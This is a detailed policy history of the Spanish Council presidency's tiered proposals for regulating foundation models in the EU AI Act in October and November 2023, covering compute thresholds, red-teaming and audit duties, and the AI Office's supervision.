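# The Spanish Council presidency's tiered proposals for foundation models in the EU AI Act, autumn 2023

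## The AI Act negotiations before the Spanish proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, reached a political agreement on it in December 2023. In the last months of negotiations, one of the most contested questions was how the law should treat foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The GPT models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT are an example. In October and November 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed light duties for the makers of all foundation models and heavier ones for the makers of the most powerful. Spain was trying to bridge two positions, one drafted before the release of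 ChatGPT and the other after.

### How a trilogue works

Most EU laws need the Council and the Parliament to adopt the same text. To agree on one, they hold trilogues, informal closed meetings where their negotiators and the Commission look for a compromise. According to The Parliament Magazine, the Parliament sends the chair or a vice-chair of the responsible committee, the rapporteur (the member who steers the file) and "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups, while the Commission mediates. The Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure* distinguishes technical meetings between experts from political meetings between members of the Parliament and ambassadors or ministers. A trilogue deal is not binding until the Council and the Parliament have formally approved it.

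The presidency, the member state that chairs the Council for six months, negotiates on the Council's behalf. Spain held it from July to December 2023. The presidency speaks for all the governments and needs a mandate from them, which it gets from Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU. Below Coreper, a working party of national experts goes through the technical detail.

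The preparation for the October 2023 trilogue was typical of the negotiations. In a note of 25 September, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023), the Spanish presidency told Coreper that it had held ten technical meetings with the Parliament since July and had discussed the compromise texts in the working party. It then asked the ambassadors where they could be flexible. One question concerned an exemption for micro and small companies whose AI systems rate people's credit or price their life and health insurance. The presidency was ready to drop the exemption because it reasoned that the harm to a person's rights would not depend on the size of the company.

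The Council gave its papers on the Act the same title, so readers can distinguish them only by date. The papers were marked LIMITE, meaning restricted circulation, and outsiders first learned of their contents from leaks and press reports. Several are now on the Council's website.

Spain had little time to conclude the AI Act negotiations. Agreement on the Act was one of its digital priorities when it took office, according to the newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The first two political trilogues, on 14 June and 18 July 2023, settled only some of the easier chapters. Belgium was due to take over the presidency in January 2024, and the European elections were to follow in June. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) warned that a missed deadline could delay the Act considerably or even cause it to fail.

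### A law about uses

The Commission had built its proposal on a risk-based approach, under which a company's duties depend on what its AI system is for. The proposal banned a few uses outright, put strict requirements on a list of high-risk uses and asked for transparency in certain low-risk cases. The Commission estimated that high-risk uses would make up no more than 5% to 15% of all applications. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes this estimate as an answer to the charge of overregulating a young market.

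This scheme depends on a system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider names in its instructions and sales material. For example, software sold to banks for rating loan applicants is on the high-risk list because of that purpose. The provider also uses the intended purpose to decide which risks to look for, which data to check and what to test.

A large language model has no single intended purpose. One customer may use it to draft emails and another to build a loan-rating tool. If the law classifies the model by what its developer intends, the model falls either outside the high-risk rules or potentially under all of them. If the law regulates only the loan-rating tool, the company that built the tool is responsible for training data it never saw and behaviour it cannot fully test. The 2021 proposal offered that company little beyond a recital (an explanatory passage without binding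 force of its own), which stated that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate". According to Kutterer, this was because the Commission had mostly narrow models in mind, trained for a single job such as classifying images, and expected the builders of systems to obtain the information they needed.

Going into the summer of 2023, the German AI Association held that duties should follow the risk of the specific use, according to the Future of Life Institute. Kutterer disputes that rules for the model itself would abandon this risk-based approach, and gives two reasons. Duties to share information with downstream companies only strengthen the cooperation that the Commission had wanted from the start. Duties aimed at the most capable models address a kind of risk that is inherently not tied to any one use, so they add a category of risk to the law without changing its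 risk-based logic. The second reason does not justify heavy duties on ordinary models, and this is where the Parliament's text was most open to criticism.

### The Council's position: high-risk uses only

The Council adopted its negotiating position, called a general approach, on 6 December 2022. The Council's treatment of general-purpose AI had changed with each presidency. Slovenia's 2021 draft left such AI outside the Act unless someone used it for a purpose the Act covered. France then introduced duties for general-purpose AI that might be used in high-risk systems, and the Czech presidency reworked them for the general approach.

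Article 4b of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) covered "general purpose AI systems", which the Council defined by their generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, question answering or translation. The term also covered models, since the duties applied even where a provider supplied only a pre-trained model. If such a system could be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one, it had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Because general purpose systems lacked a specific intended purpose, providers had to read any mention of an intended purpose in those requirements as "possible use" in a high-risk system.

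None of these requirements would apply immediately. The Commission first had to adapt them to general-purpose AI in an implementing act, a later rule that fills in the details of a law, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Council preferred this instrument because it left the member states the final say. According to Kutterer, it also allowed governments whose views were diverging to avoid settling the matter in 2022.

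Article 4c exempted providers from Article 4b if they had explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. Kutterer concludes that model providers could have avoided regulation through their usage policies, and the Future of Life Institute urged the negotiators not to let large companies escape in this way. The exemption was somewhat narrower than this suggests, because the exclusion had to be in good faith, it failed if the provider had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse, and a provider that learned of misuse had to act against it. But almost any developer of a general model can expect some misuse, so the scope of the exemption would have depended on how strictly the authorities interpreted "sufficient reasons".

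Coreper had approved this text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The Parliament's position: every foundation model

The Parliament took longer, which gave it time to react. It adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The amendments added the term "foundation model" and a new Article 28b to the legal text. CMS Law-Now's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the Parliament did this because of the models' growing importance in the AI value chain and the possible effects of a lack of control over them.

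Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington, went through the version that the responsible committees had agreed in May. A foundation model was an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Before putting one on the market, its provider had to:

- show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law;
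- examine its data sources for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- meet sustainability standards;
- write extensive technical documentation and usable instructions for the companies building on the model;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Kutterer adds that, under the plenary text, they had to disclose that output was AI-generated and design the model so that it would not generate illegal content.

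These duties applied whether or not a model was put to a high-risk use, and they did not vary with the model's power or its provider's resources, so a start-up with a modest model had the same obligations as OpenAI. *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?*, an essay from Open Future, a think tank that promotes open access to technology, criticised Article 28b for using the word "appropriate" six times, too often for a provider to know what compliance means, and for treating a model deployed at scale in the same way as code in an open repository. Executives from 150 businesses, including Siemens and Heineken, signed an open letter against what they called disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and asked for broad principles instead of heavy rules for foundation models. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs, replied that the signatories had not read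 the text and were reacting to a few aggressive lobbyists.

The Spanish presidency later played down the differences between the two institutions. In a Council note of 28 November 2023, it told Coreper that they had the same concerns but had looked at different parts of the value chain. This was a fair account of their motives, but they disagreed about whether a model with no high-risk use should carry any duties of this kind, and about whether the law itself or a later act should set out those duties. Neither side had proposed to treat powerful models differently from weak ones.

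### Two tiers, by word of mouth

The Commission seems to have introduced the idea of tiers to the trilogues at the third political meeting, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October 2023. The evidence is thin, as it comes from unnamed sources cited by the news service Contexte. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) quotes Contexte's report through a newsletter by the agency AWO. According to this account, the Commission suggested orally that all foundation models should follow a set of good practices, such as documentation, verification of sources and testing. Models and general-purpose AI systems "with significant impact" would also face measures such as evaluations or third-party audits, which the report equates with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or cause harm). Nobody had settled how to define significant impact,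 though one source said "size could be a criterion".

The official papers neither confirm nor contradict this. Foundation models were not among the three topics on which the presidency had sought agreement in Strasbourg, and in the Council of the EU's note of 17 October 2023 it recorded only that talks on those three were inconclusive. The dates are consistent with the account, since Contexte expected the Commission's idea to go to the member states on 6 October, and the presidency consulted them on possible compromises between 4 and 12 October. The same note of 17 October contained Spain's first written version, which by then had three sets of duties: for all foundation models, for "very capable" ones, and for general-purpose AI systems used at scale. Open Future welcomed the Commission's idea as close to its own July proposal.

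The EU had already passed two laws in 2022 that put extra duties on the largest digital companies. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), all online platforms owe basic due diligence, and platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission designates "gatekeepers", companies whose services stand between businesses and their customers, based partly on whether they have 45 million consumers and 10,000 businesses as users. A company that disputes its status under the DSA has to go to court, as Zalando and Amazon did. Under the DMA it can first argue its case to the Commission, as Microsoft did for its search engine Bing and Apple did for iMessage. Kutterer finds the DSA's two levels of duty and the DMA's right to contest a designation in the rules for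 models that the institutions agreed in December 2023.

The parallel is weaker for setting a threshold. The number of users measures a platform's reach, which is a large part of what makes its failures systemic. A model's size gives only a rough estimate of what the model can do, regardless of who uses it.

### Measuring a model by its training compute

A model's size could mean its number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training, or the amount of data used to train it. Training compute, the measure that came to dominate the negotiations, combines the two. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

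For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments into which developers cut the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, but it is good enough for comparing models that differ by factors of ten.

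Llama 2 70B, the largest model Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. According to Kutterer, the thresholds under discussion in the trilogues ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, so the model could have fallen well above or far below the threshold, depending on which one was chosen. Its training compute was about a twelfth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the December agreement. A model with the same number of parameters would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

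FLOP is a count of floating-point operations, but people easily mistake it for a speed because engineers also rate computers in floating-point operations per second, abbreviated FLOPS or FLOP/s. Kutterer makes this mistake, describing the threshold's "FLOPs" as a measure of a computer's processing speed, although the calculation later in the same paper multiplies speed by the seconds of training, which gives a count. In its note of 28 November, the presidency correctly defined a floating-point operation as a single mathematical operation or assignment. The difference matters to anyone applying the law, because training Llama 2 70B would take the same amount of compute whether it ran for about ten days on a thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at full load, or for nearly 27 years on a single chip.

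## The options paper of 17 October 2023

Spain put the tiers in writing a week before the trilogue of 24 October. Until then, they had been discussed only orally. Contexte described the Commission's idea, as did Bloomberg's *Biggest AI Systems Poised for Stricter Set of EU Rules* (2023), published on 6 October. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the negotiators backed extra constraints on the biggest systems and wanted to avoid overburdening start-ups, but had no written draft yet.

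### A list of possible compromises

The Council of the EU's note of 17 October is 29 pages long, with about six on foundation models and their supervision. The presidency hoped to reach a provisional agreement at the coming trilogue on some topics, including the classification of high-risk systems. It wanted only political guidance on the others, which included foundation models. For these it described "potential landing zones", meaning compromises both sides might accept, "without concrete drafting proposals". If the Parliament and the Council reached a common understanding, their experts would turn it into articles, and the presidency would ask Coreper for a new mandate before the trilogue of 6 December.

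The presidency therefore asked the ambassadors only for early feedback on the tiers. On 20 October the ambassadors revised the presidency's mandate on another part of the same paper, the testing of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, according to the Council of the EU's note of 24 November 2023. The governments had commented on the tiers but not agreed to them when Spain went into the trilogue.

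Journalists obtained the paper almost at once. The policy news site Euractiv reported on it in *AI Act: EU countries headed to tiered approach on foundation models amid broader compromise* (2023), and Contexte also had a copy, according to Table.Media's *AI Act: Spain makes new proposals for trilogue* (2023). The paper is now on the Council's website, and some of the press summaries do not match it. InCyber's *AI Act towards three-tiered generative AI regulation*, which relied on Bloomberg, reported that generative AI would have to meet transparency requirements "to be granted authorization" in the EU, but the presidency had not proposed an authorisation scheme.

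### Duties for every foundation model

The presidency suggested defining a foundation model as one "capable to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". The definition dropped the Parliament's reference to training on broad data and relied on performance alone. Implementing acts would later set benchmarks for the tasks and for competence. Until then, the developer of a moderately capable model could not have been sure whether the law covered it.

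Under the Council of the EU's note, every provider of such a model would have had to:

- document the model and how it was trained, including the results of internal red-teaming;
- evaluate the model against standardised benchmarks before release, and document this too;
- give information and documentation to the companies building on the model;
- enable those companies to test the model themselves;
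- cooperate with the authorities, who could ask for the documentation after an alert.

The aim was to help downstream companies, which could not build safe and compliant systems on a model they knew little about. The presidency listed the results of internal red-teaming as part of the documentation, but did not list the red-teaming itself as a separate duty. It seems to have assumed that every developer would do some.

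The presidency also listed separate copyright duties for foundation model providers. They would have to show that they respected copyright holders' right to keep their works out of training data, and publish a summary of the content they had used. The Parliament had asked for such a summary only from providers of generative models. Providers of AI systems that generated content would have to make their output detectable as AI-generated.

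On the day of the trilogue, the European AI Forum, an association of European AI organisations, published *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the AI companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. They did not oppose tiers in principle, but they found the baseline duties too general to put into practice and worried about their business secrets and operating costs. Vague duties were to be expected in a paper that left the drafting for later. The concern about secrets was more serious, because the presidency wanted providers to share documentation with their customers and had not said what providers could withhold.

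### Duties for very capable models

The presidency justified the upper tier by citing "possible systemic risk", for example to public health, or to democratic processes through massive disinformation. A provider would have to submit a very capable model to regular external red-teaming before releasing it, and again if the provider retrained it. The provider would also have to set up a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones.

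The external testers would come from a register kept by the AI Office, a new body inside the Commission. The Office would vet the testers and receive their results. The presidency modelled the scheme on the "trusted flaggers" of the Digital Services Act, organisations whose reports of illegal content must get priority from online platforms.

After a model's release, the Office would organise regular compliance controls by independent auditors or researchers. The presidency gave them only the task of checking the transparency duties, so they might never have examined whether a provider's measures against systemic risk worked. For the risk assessment itself, the presidency relied largely on cooperation because it considered the understanding of systemic risks too immature for detailed rules. It wanted providers to compare their practices in a forum and write a voluntary code of conduct. The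 Commission would endorse the code, and the Office would monitor whether providers followed it. The Office could also investigate after an alert and, as a last resort, suspend a model.

Google opposed compulsory external red-teaming in a position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory has put online. Google argued that there were no settled standards for how much access testers should get, which weaknesses they should look for or how they should disclose them. It also argued that qualified testers were scarce and that one tester might see several competitors' secrets. Google proposed that companies disclose how they did their red-teaming instead of what they found.

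These were real obstacles in 2023. Vetting could have helped with competence and confidentiality, although it would not have produced more testers. But under Google's alternative, the Office would have known how a company had searched for dangers but not whether it had found any.

### What "very capable" meant

The presidency defined a very capable foundation model as one with abilities "beyond the current state-of-the-art", which experts might not yet fully understand. It conceded that nobody yet had the tools to predict or measure such capabilities, which meant it could not apply its definition directly. The European AI Forum took this as an admission that there was no widely accepted definition, although the presidency had offered its own.

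It therefore proposed to use training compute as a proxy. The note of 17 October gives no number. The threshold would match the compute expected of the most capable models due in 2024 and 2025, so that the law would catch the most advanced models at the time it entered into force. The classification would then work as follows:

1. The law would presume that a model was very capable once its training compute reached the threshold.
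2. The provider would have to notify the AI Office.
3. In the notification, the provider could try to show that the model was not very capable after all.
4. The Office could, exceptionally, place a model below the threshold in the upper tier, notably if scientists had raised the alarm and it had investigated.

The presidency regarded compute as a temporary proxy for capabilities. It acknowledged that the proxy came from very recent research covering only large language models. It expected implementing acts to set out ways of measuring capabilities, which would guide changes to the threshold. Google and the European AI Forum rejected compute as a measure of risk.

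The presidency mentioned two further metrics, the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on the model. The authorities could count these applications if companies named the underlying model when they registered a high-risk system. This count would have linked the upper tier to the Act's original focus on uses, but it fits the definition badly, because a modest model could have counted as "very capable" merely by being popular with makers of recruitment and credit-rating software.

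Read literally, the definition also excluded the best models of the day. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in October 2023, was the state of the art and so could not exceed it. Yet Bloomberg had reported that the negotiators were worried about models such as GPT-4. Tudorache, the Parliament's co-rapporteur, told Fleming-Jones that any definition would include ChatGPT because it was "at the top of the food chain" (*EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, 2023). Excluding GPT-4 might have had little practical effect on OpenAI, which could be expected to have newer models by the time the Act applied, but it would have mattered for GPT-4 itself and for any competitor that had only caught up with it.

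### General-purpose AI systems at scale

The third set of duties covered general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems, which the presidency defined as systems built on a foundation model, such as chatbots. It argued that wide adoption could make these products riskier. The test for these duties was separate from the one for very capable models, so a chatbot could meet it even if the underlying model was ordinary, while a very capable model with few customers would not trigger it. Press reports of a "three-tiered" plan made the dutieslook like a further step above those for very capable models. InCyber, for instance, described a category of "large-scale" models.

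A system would have counted as used at scale if it had "[10 000]" registered business users, meaning developers, or "[45 million]" registered end users, depending on the type of system. The square brackets are in the Council of the EU's note and show that the figures were provisional. The Digital Markets Act uses the same figures but normally requires a gatekeeper to reach both.

A company can easily count users who access its system through an application programming interface (API), because they need an account to send requests to its servers. Counting is much harder when developers download the software as a library and run it on their own machines, because the provider may never learn who uses it. The presidency recognised this and left the counting method to an implementing act.

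Providers above the threshold would have had to submit to regular red-teaming by vetted outsiders, with the results going to the AI Office, and to maintain a system for assessing and reducing risks. Both duties were nearly identical to those for very capable models. The Office's proposed powers also included compliance controls of these systems, although the presidency had not listed such controls among the duties. A provider could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks of wide adoption. The presidency also considered extending the duties to smaller systems that created risks providers could not adequately address in the underlying model.

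The paper would have applied a revised version of the Council's 2022 rules to every GPAI system, regardless of size. Providers would have to state whether customers could use their systems for high-risk purposes. Those that allowed such uses would have to meet the high-risk requirements for each one, while those that excluded them would have to introduce measures to detect and prevent them. This would have closed part of the loophole in the Council's earlier text.

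### One chatbot under two tiers

Suppose a company trains a model above the compute threshold and offers a chatbot built on it, which 50 million people in the EU register to use. The model is a very capable foundation model, so the company must document and benchmark it, assess its systemic risks, accept audits and have vetted outsiders attack it. The chatbot is a GPAI system used at scale, so the company must also assess its systemic risks and have vetted outsiders attack it. If the company also lets banks rate loan applicants with the chatbot, the high-risk requirements apply to that use. If a second company licensed the model and offered the chatbot instead, the two companies would divide these duties.

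There is a case for testing both the model and the chatbot built on it, because the chatbot adds instructions, filters and often tools such as web search. Tests of the model alone cannot show whether these additions work or what new weaknesses they bring. But many of the results would be the same. A model that readily invents facts will probably do so inside the chatbot as well, and a company that provides both would report this to the Office under two headings.

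The presidency wrote that the relation between reducing risk in the model and reducing it in the system needed "further consideration", and it wanted to avoid a disproportionate burden, especially on smaller companies. It had also not decided whether the model or the system would need safeguards against illegal or harmful output.

Google wanted the negotiators to reject the third tier. In its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, it argued that the tier overlapped substantially with the rest of the Act, especially the rules for very capable models. National authorities would enforce most of the Act while the AI Office enforced the tiers, and Google expected this split to make enforcement more costly and less consistent. Google also objected that nobody had identified a specific risk of GPAI systems at scale, that the category covered very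 different kinds of AI, and that the number of users was a poor measure of danger, since a system used by a few decision-makers in critical sectors could do more harm than one used by millions for trivial tasks. Google wanted to regulate GPAI systems only in high-risk applications and to address the most advanced models in a code of practice.

The overlap was real, as the chatbot shows, and Google had an obvious interest as a developer of both large models and a widely used chatbot, Bard. Its claim about the missing risk is weaker, because Google itself granted that harm from known risks might become more likely as more people used a system, which was the presidency's reason for the tier. The overlap was a reason to merge the two sets of tests where one company provided both model and chatbot, but it did not justify exempting a popular chatbot built on an ordinary model from outside testing,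 since the upper tier would not have covered such a chatbot.

### The trilogue of 24 October

The negotiators met in Brussels on the evening of 24 October and settled how to classify high-risk systems. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) describes four exemptions for systems on the high-risk list that do "purely accessory" work. The exemptions covered systems that perform a narrow procedural task, detect deviations from patterns of decision-making, do not influence a decision such as whether to grant a loan, or merely improve the quality of work, as a grammar checker does. Consumer and privacy groups worried that companies would judge for themselves whether their systems qualified.

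Accounts differ on what happened to the tiers. According to the law firm's sources, the negotiators agreed on a tiered approach, with central supervision by the AI Office and stricter duties for "high-impact" models, a name that had replaced "very capable" within days of the options paper. IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023), in which the association of privacy professionals summarises Euractiv's reporting, mentions only general guidance, and Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reports progress. The most cautious account came from the presidency, which told Coreper a month later, in the Council of the EU's note of 24 November, that the negotiators had explored possible compromises on foundation models and made "no agreements".

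These accounts are compatible if the negotiators accepted the principle of tiers without agreeing on a text. They had no text to agree on, and the presidency had no mandate from the governments to commit the Council to one. The presidency also had reason to play down any understanding with the Parliament, since it was now asking the ambassadors for that mandate.

The negotiators still had to decide what made a model "high-impact", which uses of AI to prohibit and what exceptions to allow the police. They also disagreed about how to fund the AI Office. The presidency had suggested paying for its extra staff through levies on very capable models and GPAI systems at scale, but Morgan Lewis reports that the Parliament's negotiators opposed financing the Office by a fee. The negotiators planned nine technical meetings and hoped to settle the remaining issues as a package on 6 December. Tudorache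 had told Fleming-Jones that a final deal was possible in mid-November if the October meeting went well.

### What the Parliament gave up

The Parliament had wanted a single set of duties for every foundation model, and the tiers were a retreat from that. In the options paper, only very capable models and GPAI systems at scale still carried a duty to assess and reduce risks. Kutterer notes that the Parliament had also wanted providers to involve independent experts in this work. The presidency limited outside testing to the same two groups. Its lists of duties for foundation models also omitted, at every level, several of the Parliament's other demands, including checks of the training data for bias, sustainability standards and registration in an EU database.

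The Parliament kept the principle that mattered most to Tudorache, its chief negotiator, which was that the Act should include rules for foundation models. Before the trilogue he told Fleming-Jones that he saw no scenario in which those rules would disappear, and predicted a "further refinement of what actually falls under this provision". He acknowledged that the term had come to include smaller models and said that the negotiators were looking for technical criteria to decide which ones the rules should cover. He was thus prepared to accept a narrower scope before the meeting began. In return, vetted outside experts would test the strongest models, and an EU body could suspend them. The Council would have to accept duties for models that nobody put to a high-risk use, which its member governments had not yet agreed to do.

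## The draft articles of November 2023

On Sunday 5 November, twelve days after the October trilogue, the presidency circulated the first draft of the tiers as legal text. The presidency now called upper-tier models "high-impact foundation models" and left the Commission to decide later which models qualified. It never officially published the draft, so outsiders know its contents from lawyers' summaries, press reports and a few phrases that reappear in later Council documents.

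### What happened on which day

Taylor Wessing gives the date of 5 November and the fullest summary of the draft articles. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, give the same date and summary, but they work for the firm and were updating its analysis, so the two publications count as one source. The consultancy Publyon's newsletter, *Digital Policy Update*, independently confirms that a first legal draft leaked, containing definitions and duties for foundation models, "high-impact" models and general-purpose AI systems.

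The press first reported on the draft on Tuesday 7 November. A scheme for supervising the models became known the same day. According to *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Akin, the presidency also proposed the scheme that day. None of the accounts establishes whether it was a separate paper or part of Sunday's draft that reporters described separately. On 8 November the Parliament's two rapporteurs sent their colleagues a reply with their own criteria for the upper tier.

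Accounts of the breakdown that followed differ. Taylor Wessing places it on 9 November, in the Council's working party on telecommunications, and adds that the Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. The Parliament does not sit in the Council's working parties, so the firm seems to have merged a meeting among the governments with one between the institutions. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) dates the deadlock to 10 November, five days after the draft.

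### Foundation models and the products built on them

Taylor Wessing quotes a definition of a foundation model that it attributes to the Council without naming a document. This definition almost certainly comes from the presidency's draft, because the October definition was shorter and the Commission's text of 19 November no longer used the term. The member governments had not approved that draft.

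Under this definition, a foundation model was "a large AI model that is trained on a large amount of data" and could competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks. Its examples were generating video, text or images, "conversing in lateral language" (apparently a slip for "natural language"), computing and writing computer code. The presidency had kept the October definition's test of competence and restored a reference to training data. The Parliament had asked for "broad" data, which concerns variety, while the new wording concerned quantity. It gave no figure for either use of "large", so the scope of the law remained as uncertain as before.

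The draft defined general-purpose AI more loosely than the October paper had. Such a system "may be based on an AI model", could include ordinary software, and could serve many purposes "through a user interface", whether people used it directly or companies built it into other AI systems. The mention of a user interface fits direct use better than integration, because a company that builds a chatbot into its own product usually connects to it through an API, and its customers may never see the original interface.

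### What "high-impact" meant

None of the November accounts quotes the definition of a high-impact model. The most likely wording is in the Council's press release on the December agreement, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023) reproduced. It describes these models as trained with a large amount of data and having "advanced complexity, capabilities, and performance well above the average". The law blog Internet and Technology Law quotes the rest of the Council's sentence, which says they "can disseminate systemic risks along the value chain".

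The Council's press officers cannot have taken this wording from the definitions then under negotiation. The negotiators had replaced the term "foundation model" in the Council of the EU's note of 28 November and the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023) of 6 December, and were comparing models with the most advanced ones, not with the average. But the press release also defines a foundation model, and its definition matches the one Taylor Wessing had quoted in November, including the "lateral language". The press officers evidently took that definition from the earlier draft, and probably took the other from it too. The upper tier of 5 November therefore very probably rested on above-average capabilities and on risks passed down the value chain.

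The value chain runs from the developer of a model through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them. Verfassungsblog explains that security gaps and discriminatory biases in one foundation model can spread along this chain to many applications. A bank and a recruitment agency that build on the same model may both inherit its biases, and neither may be able to trace them to their source. This risk was a reason for the upper tier that did not depend on any single use. However, a mediocre model with many customers spreads its flaws in the same way, and the definition would have left it in the baseline tier.

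Comparing models with the average solved one problem in the October paper, which required a very capable model to exceed the state of the art and so, read literally, excluded GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly well above the average in November 2023. But an average depends on which models are counted. If ten models score 50 points on a test and an eleventh scores 90, the average is about 54, and only the eleventh is well above it. If developers then release fifty small models that score 20 points each, the average falls to about 26. The ten models that scored 50 are now at nearly twice the average, although they have not changed. A run of strong new models would raise the average and could push older models out of the upper tier.

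DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, objected that the criteria for both labels, "highly capable" and "high impact", had no clear link to the risk of systems built on the models. It wanted any technical measure to be based on scientific consensus and on consultation with industry, academics and civil society. The objection applies fully to the comparison with the average, which measures only relative strength. It applies less to the phrase about systemic risks, although the reported wording gives no test for when a risk is systemic.

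### Eighteen months to set the criteria

According to Taylor Wessing, the presidency wanted to require the Commission to set the criteria for defining the most powerful models in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself, so that it could legislate on such an important decision.

"Secondary legislation" could mean implementing acts, which the Commission adopts under the control of a committee of member-state experts, or delegated acts, which the Parliament or the Council can veto. Implementing acts are more likely. In October the presidency had planned to use them for measuring capabilities, and in the Council of the EU's note of 28 November it told the ambassadors that it intended to insist on them. But it did not avoid delegated acts altogether, since one report of the supervision scheme mentions them for choosing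 outside testers.

Taylor Wessing's account is the only source for the 18-month deadline. The Council's 2022 position also gave the Commission 18 months to adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, and the presidency proposed the same period for that task again on 28 November. The firm is not very likely to have confused the two deadlines, because it describes a dispute with the Parliament specifically about the criteria for the most powerful models.

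The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so under the November plan the criteria would have been due by February 2026. The Commission could have waited until after 2025 to decide which models belonged in the upper tier, although in October the presidency had wanted a threshold that fitted the leading models of 2024 and 2025.

### The duties of each tier

Reports of the draft's duties are less complete than reports of the October paper. Taylor Wessing introduces several items with "for example", so a duty missing from its list may still have been in the draft. Red-teaming appears in other accounts, including those from Akin, Verfassungsblog and Digital Watch (*EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models*).

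| Reported duty or check | All foundation models | High-impact models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of performance and limits | Yes | Yes | Taylor Wessing |
| Proof of compliance with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Taylor Wessing |
| Registration in the EU's public database | Not reported | Yes | Taylor Wessing |
| Assessment of systemic risks | Not reported | Yes | Taylor Wessing |
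| Red-teaming | Not reported | Yes | Akin, Digital Watch, Verfassungsblog |
| Audits | The Commission could order them | Yes, as a duty of the provider | Digital Watch, Taylor Wessing |

The baseline tier had the broadest support of any part of the draft. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) compared the Parliament's position, the Spanish proposal and the later plan of France, Germany and Italy, and found that the mandatory requirements in all three focused mainly on transparency.

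In October, the presidency had left out registration, which the Parliament had demanded. The November draft articles included it, but only for the upper tier. A public register would at least have shown outsiders which models were subject to the stricter rules.

Accounts of red-teaming differ somewhat. Verfassungsblog describes red-teaming before a model's release and audits afterwards as duties in the tiered approach, which it attributes to the Parliament and the presidency together. It may be describing the October paper, which includes both duties. Akin presents red-teaming as a tool that the Commission would have to use when supervising high-impact models. The difference matters for safety because tests that start with an investigation may come only after the public is using the model.

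### How the Commission would supervise the models

Akin and Digital Watch agree on the outline of the supervision scheme. Most of the detail comes from *EU's AI Governance Framework Takes Shape*, an unsigned article on the website Multiplatform.ai. It reads like an automatic rewrite of a press report and calls the trilogues "trilogies", so its finer details may be unreliable. But its account of the scientific panel is better supported, because Kutterer lists the panel's tasks under the December agreement in nearly the same words.

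The Commission would have had exclusive power to supervise the duties of both tiers. National authorities would not have dealt with foundation models, which would have spared developers up to 27 different interpretations of the rules. The Commission could have opened an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint. According to the Multiplatform.ai article, only the scientific panel and companies that had a contract with the model's provider could have complained. A consumer group or an independent researcher who found a dangerous flaw would have had to persuade one of them, or the Commission, to act.

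The Commission could then ask the provider for its documentation on what the model could and could not do, and might also obtain it through the companies building on the model. If the documentation raised concerns, the Commission could request more information, start a dialogue with the provider and require corrective measures.

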